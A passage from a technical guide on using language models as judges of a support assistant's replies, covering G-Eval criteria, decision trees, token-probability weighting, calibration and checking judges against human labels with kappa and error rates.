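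For the shop, worsening a reply could mean changing the time limit or reversing the conclusion. For example, if nine of ten worsened replies score lower, sensitivity is 0.9, and if rewording moves scores by 0.06 on average, stability is 0.94. Sensitivity counts any drop, even one from 0.95 to 0.90 that leaves a wrong reply well above the threshold, so a pass-or-fail test should also count the worsened replies that still pass.

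### Common faults

Putting several qualities into one score is an easy mistake. HexDocs' *GEval Metric*, the documentation for a version of the metric in the programming language Elixir, rightly warns against the criterion "The response should be good". It instead recommends requiring the response to answer the question directly, be factually accurate and stay under 100 words, but this still puts three qualities into one score. The 60-day answer meets two of the three requirements, so a judge model might give it a 6, which passes at the default threshold.

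DeepEval warns that a judge model may apply a long list of conditions unevenly, and that G-Eval is poor at counting. The word limit should therefore be checked in code, and accuracy should have its own score. Too many separate scores can also be a problem, and DeepEval suggests using no more than five metrics in total, including one or two specific to the application.

Undefined words cause trouble even when the criterion covers just one quality. Confident AI recommends replacing "accurate" with something like "does not contradict" a named source. It also prefers bands with numbers, such as two or three contradictions, to labels such as "low accuracy". G-Eval is weak at counting, so this probably works best with very small numbers. For tone, DeepEval suggests judging by visible features such as word choice and formality. A criterion such as "apologises once and doesn't blame the customer"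 is easier to apply than "is empathetic".

Confident AI's sample criterion for a medical chatbot covers whether an answer is relevant and helpful to the question, with a heavy penalty for unhelpful answers and less importance given to relevance. This criterion is flawed because it combines two qualities in one score and defines neither. The judge model also has no medical source to check the answer against, so it could rate confident but dangerous advice as very helpful.

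The remedy is to supply the right source. DeepEval's retrieval context field holds the documents that the application retrieved. If the shop's assistant retrieved an old policy page with a 60-day limit, its 60-day answer agrees with that page. Checking the answer against the page tests only whether the assistant followed its source. To test whether the customer got the right answer, the developers have to supply the current policy themselves.

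The current policy also helps with step 5. Suppose the shop does offer store credit after 30 days. The reference answer doesn't mention it, so a judge model with no other source would fail a reply that correctly mentioned it.

DeepEval advises including only the fields that the criterion or steps mention, because irrelevant text lowers the quality of the scores. The question is a borderline case. The judge model can compare the reworded answer with the reference answer without the question, but a reply such as "No, I'm afraid not" makes sense only alongside it. If the developers include the question, step 2 should tell the judge model to use it.

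### One graded score, separate checks or a decision tree

The shop's steps lead to a single graded score. The developers could instead ask three yes/no questions:

- Does the reply reach the same conclusion as the reference answer?
- Does any time limit in the reply match the reference answer?
- Is the reply free of unsupported promises?

The developers then have to decide how to combine the answers. The table assumes that the judge model answers every question correctly.

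| Reply | Conclusion | Time limit | Promises | Average | All three required |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reworded answer | Yes | Yes | Yes | 1.00 | Pass |
| "Our limit is 30 days, so five weeks is no problem" | No | Yes | Yes | 0.67 | Fail |
| 60-day answer | No | No | Yes | 0.33 | Fail |

With a threshold of 0.5, the plain average passes the second reply, even though it tells the customer the opposite of the truth. Giving the conclusion more weight can help. If it counts double, the reply scores 2/4, or 0.50, and still passes. If it counts triple, the reply scores 2/5, or 0.40, and fails. DeepEval's JevEval metric supports weighted questions and sends them to Jev, a specialised model that returns probabilities instead of text. DeepEval's sample gives a weight of 2 to the statement that the output contradicts nothing in the reference answer, and adds a four-level question about how closely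 the two match.

Requiring every check to pass avoids the weighting problem but produces more false fails. Suppose the judge model answers each question correctly 95% of the time, and its errors are independent. An acceptable reply passes all three checks with probability 0.95³, or about 86%, so about 14% of acceptable replies fail. With ten checks, about 40% would fail. Real errors are probably not independent, but each additional check can still reject a good reply.

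A decision tree asks the questions in order and lets the first answer determine what happens next. DeepEval's DAG metric, named after the directed acyclic graph, builds such trees from four kinds of node. A task node prepares the text, for example by extracting one field. A binary judgement node asks a yes/no question, a non-binary one allows several answers, and a verdict node ends the path with a score. For the returns test, the tree could be:

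1. Does the reply reach the same conclusion as the reference answer? If not, score 0.
2. Does it make an unsupported promise? If so, score 0.3.
3. Is its time limit the same, different or missing? Score 1, 0 or 0.7.

Now the reply that says five weeks is no problem scores 0 at the first question, whatever else it gets right. The tree also applies the shop's rules in a fixed order, which numbered steps in a prompt can't guarantee.

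DeepEval describes the DAG metric as deterministic. The answers at each step determine the route through the tree, but a judge model gives those answers, and they can vary. DeepEval's example first asks a judge model whether a sales email has four sentences or fewer, then uses G-Eval to score the email's persuasiveness. Ordinary code could count the sentences more reliably, and the same article says G-Eval is poor at counting.

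Trees also need rules that people can write down, like those in the returns policy. People mostly can't write such rules for persuasiveness, so a graded score makes sense for the second half of DeepEval's example. The article includes no measurements of whether trees match human judgments more closely than G-Eval does.

Some tools write the yes/no questions themselves. Google Cloud's *Define your evaluation metrics* describes a service that generates a set of checks for each prompt. Its example checks for an email about an event include whether the tone is friendly, whether the email mentions 15 September, and whether it says vegetarian options will be available. Developers can generate the checks once, review them and reuse them for every model they compare, so the checks don't change between runs.

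This works well when the prompt contains the requirements, as the email request does. The question about the shoes doesn't contain the shop's policy, so the generated checks might test whether the reply gives a clear answer and mentions a time limit, and the 60-day answer would pass both. Strands Agents, a toolkit for building agents, lets developers add the missing information. Its yes/no evaluator normally infers the user's goal from the conversation, but it can instead check a written assertion, for example that the agent confirmed the cities and date before searching for flights.

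### What the measured comparisons show

Ryan and colleagues provide the best available comparison of one score with several, although they used graded dimensions rather than yes/no checks. They tested three approaches on five sets of outputs that people had rated. The simplest gave a judge model the human raters' instructions and asked for one score. DnA-Eval had a model choose three dimensions and their weights for each request, then scored each dimension separately and combined the scores. AutoMetrics, their own method, learned its criteria and weights from human ratings. The table shows Kendall's correlation between each approach's scores and the human ratings, averaged over five runs.

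| Outputs | Judge model | One score | Three weighted dimensions | AutoMetrics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simplified sentences | GPT-4o-mini | 0.272 | 0.234 | 0.321 |
| | Qwen3-32B | 0.294 | 0.042 | 0.316 |
| Chatbot replies | GPT-4o-mini | 0.259 | 0.255 | 0.324 |
| | Qwen3-32B | 0.334 | 0.260 | 0.342 |
| Product descriptions | GPT-4o-mini | 0.161 | 0.174 | 0.334 |
| | Qwen3-32B | 0.272 | 0.232 | 0.382 |
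| Code edits | GPT-4o-mini | 0.069 | 0.152 | 0.160 |
| | Qwen3-32B | 0.025 | 0.071 | 0.145 |
| Travel plans | GPT-4o-mini | 0.199 | 0.185 | −0.034 |
| | Qwen3-32B | 0.276 | 0.353 | 0.365 |

Splitting the score into three dimensions raised the correlation in four of the ten comparisons and lowered it in six. The 95% confidence intervals overlap in seven of the ten. In the other three, the single score had the higher correlation twice and the split score once. The results for checklists were similarly mixed.

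This is weak evidence against splitting the returns test. In DnA-Eval, a model generated the dimensions by predicting what mattered for each request, whereas the shop's developers already know that the conclusion matters most. Both judge models are also much less capable than current ones. The results do show that splitting a score doesn't always improve it, so a team should try both versions on its own outputs.

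### Evaluators learned from human ratings

AutoMetrics is for teams that know which outputs people liked but not why. It starts with a description of the task and fewer than 100 human ratings, which can be as simple as a thumbs up or down. By default, a model writes 10 single-criterion judges and 5 with detailed scoring guides. AutoMetrics adds two judges, one built around examples and one with an automatically optimised prompt. It then searches these judges and a library of 48 existing metrics for the ones most relevant to the task.

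The next stage uses partial least squares regression to weight the metrics. After putting all the metrics on a common scale, it finds the weights w that maximise

cov(Xw, y)²

where X holds the metric scores, y holds the human ratings and w has length 1. In this simple version, each weight is proportional to the metric's correlation with the ratings. If three metrics have correlations of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2, the length of that list is √(0.36 + 0.09 + 0.04), or 0.7, so the weights are 0.86, 0.43 and 0.29. The software keeps the metrics with the largest weights, fits the model again and drops any generated judge whose scores run opposite to the ratings.

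Ryan and colleagues chose this kind of regression because it works even when there are about as many metrics as ratings and when the metrics largely measure the same thing. Both situations are likely when a model writes 15 criteria for one task.

AutoMetrics had the highest correlation with the ratings of the three approaches in nine of the ten comparisons. The exception was travel plans with GPT-4o-mini, where it had almost no correlation. That set contains only 72 plans, and the results varied widely between runs. Even the best result, 0.382 on product descriptions, would mean ordering only 69% of pairs the way people did if there were no ties.

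A team could use the method to discover criteria it hadn't thought of, then write the useful ones into its own steps. In the returns test, though, customers might give the friendly 60-day answer a thumbs up because they liked the news, and the regression would then learn to reward it.

### Criteria drift and versions

*Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar et al., 2024) found that people revise their criteria as they grade outputs, which the paper calls criteria drift. People need criteria to start grading, but they then see outputs that the criteria don't cover. The shop's developers might write four careful steps about the conclusion and the time limit, and think about unsupported promises only when the assistant first offers a customer store credit.

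Criteria written before anyone has looked at real outputs are only a draft. Ryan and colleagues describe how EvalGen, a tool built by Shankar and colleagues, collects a limited amount of human feedback on outputs, proposes criteria from it, and refines them with help from both a person and a model. A small team can do much the same by hand, grading 20 or 30 varied replies, noting each case the evaluation steps don't settle, revising the steps and grading the batch again.

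The second grading matters because the early grades reflect the old standard. If a developer passed a store-credit reply on Monday and added the rule about promises on Tuesday, Monday's label is now wrong. A judge model that follows the new steps would appear to make a mistake on that reply.

Drift also makes scores from different dates hard to compare. Suppose a team scores the same 100 saved replies with both versions of the steps, and 92 pass under version 1 but only 85 under version 2. The replies are the same, so the new steps account for the whole difference. If the team changes the steps and the assistant on the same day and scores only the new replies, it can't tell how much each change affected the scores.

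Each version should record everything that can change a verdict. Snowflake's *Version targeting for Cortex Agent and Cortex Analyst evaluations (General availability)* (2026) describes a good approach, in which one version number fixes the judge model, prompt, rubric and thresholds. For GEval, the record should also contain the evaluation steps, the fields, the source text and the DeepEval version. A line explaining each change, with the reply that prompted it, will help the next developer understand why a given step exists.

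According to the DeepEval changelog (2026), releases before 4.3.4 could reuse saved scores after a developer changed the score bands, because the software didn't include the bands when it checked for an earlier result. A team that tightened its bands might have seen the same scores and concluded that the change made no difference. Version 4.3.4, released on 11 November 2026, also fixed a fault that made G-Eval metrics inside a decision tree lose their score bands. Anyone who used score bands with saved scores or decision trees before that release should rerun the affected tests.

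## Choosing the judge model and reading its score

A judge model replies in text, which the testing tool has to turn into a number. The tool can use the score the judge wrote, or it can compute G-Eval's weighted average from the token probabilities behind that score. The weighted average works only if the model's provider returns token probabilities, which limits the models a team can choose.

### From the judge's reply to a number

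Kiln, a tool for building and testing AI applications, publishes the code for its version of G-Eval. The judge model first works through the evaluation steps in writing, then gives its scores in a fixed format such as {"agreement": 5}. Kiln asks the provider for the ten likeliest tokens at every position in the reply. To get a score, the code then does the following:

1. It finds the name of the quality, here "agreement", and stops with an error if the name doesn't appear exactly once.
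2. It reads the tokens after the name until it reaches a valid score, which can be a digit from 1 to 5 or the word "pass", "fail" or "critical".
3. It takes the alternatives listed at that position and discards any that aren't scores.
4. It multiplies each remaining score by its probability, adds up the results and divides by the total probability of the remaining tokens.

Providers report each probability as a natural logarithm, so the code first converts it back. For example, a log probability of −0.51 becomes e^−0.51, or 0.60. The table shows illustrative token probabilities for the reworded answer, including some for tokens that aren't scores.

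| Alternative | Log probability | Probability | Counted as |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | −0.51 | 0.60 | 5 |
| 4 | −1.61 | 0.20 | 4 |
| five | −2.30 | 0.10 | Discarded |
| N (the start of "N/A") | −2.81 | 0.06 | Discarded |
| 3 | −3.22 | 0.04 | 3 |

The three score tokens contribute 3.00 + 0.80 + 0.12 = 3.92, and their probabilities add up to 0.84, so the score is 3.92/0.84 = 4.67. Without the division, the score would be 3.92, which is too low because the remaining 0.16 of probability reflects different ways of writing the number rather than a worse reply.

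Kiln's code ignores capitals, spaces and quotation marks around a score, but it doesn't recognise number words. Counting "five" as a 5 would raise the result only slightly, to 4.70. The "N/A" token is more of a concern because it suggests that the judge might not have been able to apply the criterion. Division removes that information from the score, so it makes sense to also save the total probability of the score tokens and look at any test case where it is low.

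Code that reads the score can also pick the wrong token. A judge that discusses the possible scores before choosing one may mention a 3 and then give a 5. Kiln avoids this by searching for the score after the quality's name. Thelwall and Yang (2025), in *Implicit and Explicit Research Quality Score Probabilities from ChatGPT*, limited each reply to five tokens, which left no room for discussion. On scales that go up to 10, some models write 10 as two tokens, "1" and "0", so code that reads only the first token would read a 10 as a 1.

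Kiln's published code appears to contain a mistake. It gives "pass" the value 1 and "fail" the value 0, but its check for whether a token has a score rejects 0 because Python treats 0 as false. If the judge writes "fail", the code skips it, finds no other score and stops with an error message that the judge did not follow instructions. A later release may have fixed this. Any team can catch this kind of mistake by running its scoring code on a reply that should get the lowest score, such as the 60-day answer.

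### Judges that don't return token probabilities

One substitute is to sample the score repeatedly. Liu and colleagues drew their 20 GPT-4 scores at temperature 1, which leaves the model's token probabilities unadjusted, so the share of replies that give a 4 estimates the probability of a 4. A lower temperature would overstate the probability of the most likely score. *Iterative Critique-Refine Framework for Enhancing LLM Personalization* (Maram, Gandhi and colleagues, 2025) uses the same method with Gemma 3 27B to score generated reviews from 0 to 4 against reviews by real users.

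Twenty samples give only a rough average. With the illustrative probabilities given earlier for the reworded answer (69% on a 5, 25% on a 4 and the rest lower), individual scores have a standard deviation of 0.71. The average of n scores has a standard error of 0.71/√n, which is 0.32 for 5 samples and 0.16 for 20. An error of 0.16 is equivalent to 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1, which hardly matters for a reply that scores 0.90 when the threshold is 0.5.

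It matters more for close comparisons. The reply "Sorry, you're a few days past our return window" had a weighted score of 4.16, compared with 4.60 for the reworded answer. With 20 samples each, the two would come out in the wrong order by chance about one time in 20. Sampling also takes a lot of computation, since 500 test cases would need 10,000 scores.

The cheapest alternative is to use the single score that the judge writes. Kiln offers this as a separate mode. If a developer asks for G-Eval with a judge that returns no token probabilities, Kiln gives an error, which is inconvenient but prevents the tool from switching methods without notice.

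Support varies by provider and model:

- **OpenAI:** GPT-4o-mini returned token probabilities to Thelwall and Yang in April 2025. In *Evaluate confidence on GPT-5 response*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a developer who had used them with GPT-4 reports that GPT-5 doesn't support them.
- **Google:** Thelwall and Yang wrote in 2025 that Gemini didn't return them. Google's *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* explains how to request them through Vertex AI, the company's cloud platform.
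- **Anthropic:** The company's API had no option to return them in 2025. A team that wants Claude as its judge should plan to use written or sampled scores unless the current API reference lists such an option.

These details go out of date quickly, so it's best to send one request to the exact model and check the response, especially if it's a reasoning model. GPT-6 already restricts the temperature setting when it reasons, and it may restrict token probabilities too.

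Opik, a testing tool, requests the top 20 alternatives and computes the weighted average, according to its G-Eval documentation. The documentation warns that newer GPT-5 models and models from other providers may not return token probabilities, so scores can change when a developer switches judges. Opik's default judge, gpt-5-nano, is itself a GPT-5 model. DeepEval also describes G-Eval as a weighted average and uses gpt-5.4 by default. Neither tool's documentation explains what happens when the probabilities are missing, though the obvious fallback would be the judge's written score.

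A developer can test for this by scoring about 30 borderline replies. Both tools divide a score from 0 to 10 by 10, so weighted averages would include values such as 0.63. If every result is an exact multiple of 0.1, the tool is almost certainly using the written score. When developers connect their own judge through the custom model class that DeepEval describes, the software has no token probabilities to average, because the class's method returns only the reply's text.

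### Reasoning before the score

G-Eval's weighting works best when the judge's probability is still spread across several scores as it writes the score. If the judge has just written "The reply correctly tells the customer that she can't return the shoes", a 5 is nearly certain to follow, and the weighted score might be 4.99, barely different from the written 5. Wang, Zhang and Choi found this pattern in the experiments described earlier. Kiln's G-Eval mode can have the same problem because it always asks for reasoning first.

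The judge may still be uncertain, but the uncertainty is now in the reasoning. If r is one possible piece of reasoning and s is a score, the overall probability of the score is

p(s) = Σ_r p(r) × p(s | r)

where p(s | r) is the probability of the score once the judge has written that reasoning. The token probabilities from one reply give only p(s | r), for the reasoning that the judge happened to write.

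Take the reply about being a few days past the return window, which never states the time limit. In this illustration, the judge overlooks the omission in 70% of runs and notices it in the other 30%:

| What the judge writes first | Share of runs | Weighted score in that run |
|---|---|---|
| The reply agrees with the reference answer | 70% | 4.99 |
| The reply leaves out the time limit | 30% | 3.02 |

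The overall average is 0.7 × 4.99 + 0.3 × 3.02, or 4.40, but no single run gives a score near it. Averaging the scores from several complete replies, each with its own reasoning, estimates it. The developer can also ask for the score before the explanation, which keeps the token probabilities useful and still provides an explanation. A model that always reasons before it replies can't do this, so weighting by probability probably adds little for such models, even when their providers return the probabilities.

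Thelwall and Yang ran the largest test of weighting on replies without reasoning. They had GPT-4o-mini rate 96,800 journal articles that UK universities had submitted to the Research Excellence Framework, a national assessment of research quality. The model scored each article from 1 to 4 based on its title and abstract. The official scores for individual articles no longer exist, so Thelwall and Yang compared the model's scores with the average score of the department that submitted each article. They ran each prompt five times per article.

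Across all the articles, the weighted scores correlated more strongly with the departmental averages than scores from any other method, including an earlier prompt that let the model discuss the article first. Without the weighting, the short prompt did worse than that earlier prompt. Discussion therefore seemed to help, but weighting a short answer helped slightly more and was cheaper because the replies were short.

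The weighted scores came first in 24 of 34 fields, which together contained 98% of the articles, but in only three of ten fields in the arts and humanities. Departmental averages are a crude measure of an article's quality, but there's no obvious reason they would favour weighting over the other methods.

Thelwall and Yang also tried asking the model to estimate the percentage chance of each score, but more than half the replies gave the same list of 10%, 20%, 40% and 30%, whatever the article. That list implied a 40% chance of a 3, but more than 90% of the model's other scores for the articles that got it were 3s. The token probabilities were much closer to how often each score appeared. Asking a judge to estimate the probabilities is therefore a poor substitute when it doesn't return token probabilities.

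Token probabilities can be very lopsided even when the model writes no reasoning. In one of the study's examples, the model assigned a probability of 99.7% to a score of 3 and 0.3% to a 2, for a weighted score of 2.997. For another article, five identical requests gave weighted scores between 3.08 and 3.18. The weighted score is more detailed than the written digit, but its second decimal place doesn't mean much.

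In the study, weighting still helped a 2025 judge model when the model gave only a score, but the study didn't test weighting after written reasoning. The results also don't show whether weighting reduces mistakes at a pass threshold, because the study measured how well the scores ranked articles, and the model used a narrower range of scores than human assessors do.

### Rescaling the score

Many tools report scores from 0 to 1, and there are two common ways to convert a score from a 1–5 scale. Dividing 3.5 by 5 gives 0.70. Mapping the scale so that 1 becomes 0 and 5 becomes 1 gives (3.5 − 1)/4, or 0.625. The general formula for the second method is

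rescaled score = (score − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

The difference between the two results is (5 − score)/20. It is zero for a perfect reply and grows to 0.20 for the worst possible one, so dividing by 5 is most generous to bad replies. The examples are illustrative:

| Reply | Score from 1 to 5 | Divided by 5 | Mapped to 0–1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest possible | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.00 |
| The 60-day answer | 1.40 | 0.28 | 0.10 |
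| A borderline reply | 2.80 | 0.56 | 0.45 |
| The reworded answer | 4.60 | 0.92 | 0.90 |

At a threshold of 0.5, the borderline reply passes under the first method, where 0.5 equals 2.5 on the original scale, and fails under the second, where it equals 3.0. Neither method is wrong, but a team that moves a test from one tool to another and keeps the threshold at 0.5 may change the standard without noticing.

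Opik and DeepEval avoid the problem because they score from 0 to 10, and dividing by 10 maps that range to 0–1. Kiln doesn't rescale its weighted scores. It counts a "critical" verdict as −1, so a score that includes one can be negative.

The direction of the scale also matters. Opik's Prompt Uncertainty Judge gives 0 to the best prompts and 10 to the worst, so a test that passes scores at or above a threshold would accept the prompts it should reject.

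A test that needs only a pass or fail result may not need a graded score. In DeepEval's strict mode, a perfect output scores 1, anything else scores 0, and the threshold becomes 1. That would be too strict for the returns test unless the developers also changed the score bands, because a reply that reaches the right conclusion but leaves out the time limit would fail.

### Large, small and specially trained judges

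The judge model usually matters more than the weighting. In the 2023 experiments on news summaries, GPT-4 without weighting did much better than GPT-3.5 with it. A team shouldn't choose a much weaker judge just because it returns token probabilities.

A larger model isn't always that much better, though. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 were almost equal at judging chatbot replies. Whether a small judge is good enough depends on the task. Checking for a contradiction with a short reference answer is one of the easier tasks, so the returns test may not need the most capable model available. Deciding whether a long reply follows a complicated policy with several exceptions probably needs a stronger one.

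Maram and colleagues provide some indirect evidence on size. In their system, a critic model comments on a draft review and another model revises it. They tried Qwen 2.5 critics with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The average G-Eval scores of the finished reviews rose modestly with critic size, from 0.531 to 0.544 to 0.577 for Yelp reviews and from 0.579 to 0.588 to 0.603 for Amazon reviews. Writing useful comments isn't the same as giving accurate scores, but both require the model to notice what is wrong with a text.

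Small judges are cheaper and faster. Delay matters most when the judge has to approve a reply before the customer sees it. In a release test that runs overnight, a few extra seconds per case make little difference, and the tool can score many cases at once. Longer replies from the judge also add cost and delay. Thelwall and Yang's short prompt allowed five tokens of output, compared with 1,000 for the prompt that let the model discuss each article.

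A team can also combine two judges, sending every output to the small one and only the uncertain cases to the large one. If the small judge costs 1 unit per case, the large one costs 20, and 15% of cases go to the large judge, the average cost is 1 + 0.15 × 20, or 4 units, instead of 20. This works only if the small judge is uncertain about the cases it is likely to get wrong. If it passes the 60-day answer with high confidence, that answer won't be sent to the large judge.

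Google suggests two ways to find uncertain cases from token probabilities. One is to set a minimum probability for the chosen answer, such as 90%. The other is to flag a case if the log probabilities of the top two answers are too close. A gap of 1 means the first answer is about 2.7 times as likely as the second.

These rules were written for sorting items into categories and need adjusting for a graded score. The reworded answer had probabilities of 0.69 for a 5 and 0.25 for a 4, so the 90% rule would flag it even though either score passes. For a pass-or-fail test, adding up the probabilities of all the passing scores works better. If 3, 4 and 5 pass, the reworded answer's total is 0.98, so it doesn't need a second opinion. If a judge were split evenly between 1 and 5, the total would be 0.50, and the answer should go to the large judge or a person.

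Specially trained judges are models trained for evaluation, often of one kind. They can be small and accurate. UniEval, for example, beat G-Eval with GPT-3.5 on news summaries. However, the training data is difficult to get. *Checklist Engineering Empowers Multilingual LLM Judges* (Ghiasvand Mohammadkhani and Beigy, 2025) cites the cost and time involved as a concern in earlier work on judging several languages.

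Training a judge makes most sense for a question that many applications share. *EvalAssist* (2025) describes a tool that uses general models for criteria that users write themselves and specially trained evaluators for detecting harms and risks. Several hundred people in the organisation that built it have used it. The shop could reasonably use a ready-made detector for abusive language, but training a judge on its returns policy would be hard to justify. A general model can read the current policy in the prompt, and the developers can update that text in a minute when the policy changes.

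### JevEval and calibrated probabilities

TypeSafe AI makes Jev, the specialised model that DeepEval's JevEval metric uses. A developer can ask it to choose from a list, rate an output against described levels or estimate the probability that a statement is true. AI Engineer's *Jev CEO* explains that Jev handles several questions in one request and evaluates each independently.

Almeida (2026), the company's founder, claims in *Introducing System One Models and Jev* that Jev is about as capable as existing language models on the tasks it is designed for, and around 100 times faster and more efficient. He also claims that it can't hallucinate. Jev doesn't write sentences, so it can't invent a refund policy in one, but it can still give a high probability to a false statement, which is the error that matters for a judge.

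DeepEval's ready-made metrics can also use Jev. The default mode uses only a language model. In "hybrid" mode, a language model extracts information and writes the reasons, while Jev makes the decisions. The "system_one" mode uses Jev for everything. If a call to Jev fails in hybrid mode, the language model makes that decision instead. Verdicts in the same test run can therefore come from two different judges, so a team using this mode should record which judge made each decision.

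DeepEval describes Jev's probabilities as calibrated. According to AI Engineer, Jev was trained with the aim that answers it gives a probability of 80% are right about 80% of the time. This would be an advantage, and *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) argues that a judge needs well-calibrated confidence as well as accuracy. But the aim doesn't show that Jev's probabilities are calibrated, and even a model that is calibrated on its maker's data may not be calibrated on a shop's support replies.

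A team can check the claim by grouping Jev's answers by probability and counting how many statements in each group were true. The results here are illustrative:

| Jev's probability | Statements | True | Share true | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 0.9 | 100 | 82 | 0.82 | 0.08 |
| About 0.6 | 60 | 33 | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| About 0.1 | 40 | 6 | 0.15 | 0.05 |

The expected calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the number of statements in each group. Here it is 0.5 × 0.08 + 0.3 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.05, or 0.065. Small samples produce some gaps by chance, so the error needs a confidence interval. The software package Calzone calculates both. It is listed in the US FDA's *Catalog of Regulatory Science Tools to Help Assess New Medical Devices*, but the calculation isn't specific to medicine.

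A well-calibrated judge isn't necessarily useful. If 70% of the shop's replies are acceptable, a model that gives every reply a probability of 0.7 is perfectly calibrated, but it scores the 60-day answer the same as the reworded one. Calibration can also fail when the mix of outputs changes. The FDA lists an adjustment for this in Calzone, and the shop might need it after an update that makes wrong answers much rarer.

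When a reply must meet several conditions, its chance of being acceptable can be lower than the average of their probabilities, even if each probability is well calibrated. Suppose Jev gives a probability of 0.9 to each of three statements that must all be true. Their average is 0.9, but if they are independent, the probability that all three are true is 0.9³, or about 0.73. In general, it could be anywhere from 0.7 to 0.9, depending on how the errors overlap.

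## Checking the judge against human labels

A judge model is useful only if it separates the replies people would accept from the ones they wouldn't. To test this, the shop needs a labelled set of outputs, which people have marked acceptable or unacceptable. The developers then run the judge on the same outputs and count its mistakes.

### Building the labelled set

The outputs should come mainly from the assistant's logs, because invented replies tend to contain only the errors that developers have already thought of. A random sample is a good start, but it will include few failures. If 5% of replies are unacceptable, 200 random replies contain about 10 unacceptable ones. A judge that passes 2 of those 10 has a measured false-pass rate of 20%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 6% to 51%. If it passes 10 of 50 unacceptable replies, the rate is the same but the interval narrows to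 11% to 33%.

Finding 50 failures in a random sample would mean labelling about 1,000 replies. It's quicker to look where failures are likely, such as complaints, conversations that staff had to take over, and questions about exceptions to the policy. Replies that the judge scored low are also worth including, but if all the failures came from those, the judge would look better than it is because the set would leave out the failures it missed.

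Google's *Set up a basic judge model (part 2)*, on Chrome for Developers, recommends a smaller set of 30 to 50 input-output pairs. That is enough to expose a badly written prompt but not to show that false passes are rare. If 20 of 40 replies are unacceptable and the judge catches all 20, its actual false-pass rate could still be as high as 14%.

At least two people who know the returns policy should label every reply, without seeing each other's labels or the judge's score. They should use the same criterion and source text as the judge. Chrome for Developers' *Set up a basic judge model (part 1)* recommends pass or fail labels over numeric scores because people and models tend to bunch scores in the middle or inflate them.

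It also helps if people write down the reasons for their labels. Netflix's raters do this for the one-sentence explanations that accompany its recommendations, according to FORSMILE's *NetflixのAI審査員（LLM-as-a-Judge）* (2026). Another model then compares the judge's reasons with theirs to check that the judge rejected an explanation for the right reason. For example, a judge might correctly fail the 60-day answer but for the wrong reason, such as its informal tone.

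The next step is to measure how well the people agree. The percentage of matching labels is misleading, because two people who label replies by flipping coins will still agree half the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of outputs on which the two people agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each of them says "acceptable". Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

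Suppose two support staff label 100 replies. Both accept 70, both reject 20, and they disagree on 10. One accepts 76 in total and the other 74, so chance agreement is 0.76 × 0.74 + 0.24 × 0.26, or about 0.625. Kappa is (0.90 − 0.625)/(1 − 0.625), or about 0.73. Chrome for Developers' *Build an expert judge* sets a target of at least 0.61 and recommends a related statistic, Fleiss' kappa, for three or more people. The target is the bottom of the "substantial" agreement range, 0.61 to 0.80, on a conventional scale that GovTech, a Singapore government agency, also uses in its tool for testing judges.

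The two people then discuss the 10 disputed replies using the policy, and a third person decides any they can't settle. If a dispute leads to a new rule, they need to relabel the earlier replies it affects. The team should keep the original labels and calculate kappa from them, since a kappa calculated after the discussion would be close to 1 even if the criterion was unclear.

Finally, the developers divide the set into one portion for tuning the judge and another for the final check. They can look at the tuning portion as often as they like while they reword the steps, and any examples in the judge's prompt should come from it. All replies to the same question belong in the same portion, because otherwise the final check will contain near copies of replies already used for tuning. If the developers change the judge after seeing the final results, they need new replies to check it again.

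The labels also go out of date as the assistant and its customers change. FORSMILE reports that people at Netflix rescore about 300 items a week, and that the judge is retuned if its scores have drifted from theirs.

### Agreement when failures are rare

Suppose 190 of 200 labelled replies are acceptable. A judge that passes every reply agrees with the labels 95% of the time but catches none of the 10 failures. Its chance agreement is also 0.95 (0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 0), so its kappa is 0. The table compares it with two illustrative judges that catch some failures.

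| | Passes everything | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable replies passed, out of 10 | 10 | 2 | 5 |
| Acceptable replies failed, out of 190 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Raw agreement | 95% | 96% | 97.5% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0 | 0.65 | 0.66 |
| False-pass rate | 100% | 20% | 50% |
| False-fail rate | 0% | 3.2% | 0% |

Judge A passes 186 replies, or 93%, so its chance agreement is 0.95 × 0.93 + 0.05 × 0.07 = 0.887. Its kappa is (0.96 − 0.887)/(1 − 0.887), or 0.65. Its raw agreement is only one percentage point higher than that of the judge that passes everything, but its kappa is much higher.

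But kappa alone isn't enough to choose between the other two judges. Judge B has a slightly higher kappa than Judge A, yet it passes half of the unacceptable replies. The shop would probably prefer Judge A, because false passes do more harm than false fails. A team should therefore report the false-pass and false-fail rates beside kappa. It can then change the balance between them by moving the pass threshold.

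Kappa also depends on how common failures are. If half the labelled replies were unacceptable and Judge A kept the same two error rates, its kappa would rise from 0.65 to 0.77. Kappa from a set with added failures is therefore not comparable with kappa from a random sample.

The error rates carry over to live traffic better, provided the failures in the set resemble the real ones. If 100 of 10,000 live replies are unacceptable, Judge A would flag 80 of them and about 313 acceptable ones. About four out of five flags would be false alarms, even though the judge flags only 3.2% of acceptable replies.

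This happened on a larger scale at MagicSchool, which makes AI tools for teachers. Russell (2026), in *When Evaluators Cry Wolf*, reports that only 0.6% of the flags from its judges were correct. After the team chose a judge model for each check, softened the criteria and required several runs to agree before flagging a failure, that share rose to 49%. To check that the judges hadn't just become lenient, the team also ran them on a separate set of invented, severe failures, and all 21 judges caught every one. This is a sensible safeguard, but it doesn't show how many milder failures the new settings miss.

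The two error rates also allow a team to correct the overall pass rate. If θ is the true share of acceptable replies, the judge will report on average

pass rate = θ × (1 − false-fail rate) + (1 − θ) × false-pass rate

Lee, Zeng and colleagues, in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the example of a judge with a false-pass rate of 30% and a false-fail rate of 10%. If half the replies are acceptable, it reports a pass rate of 60%. If 95% are acceptable, it reports 87%. The same judge therefore flatters a bad assistant and undersells a good one. Solving the equation for θ gives a corrected estimate:

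θ = (pass rate − false-pass rate) / (1 − false-pass rate − false-fail rate)

### Can the judge stand in for a person?

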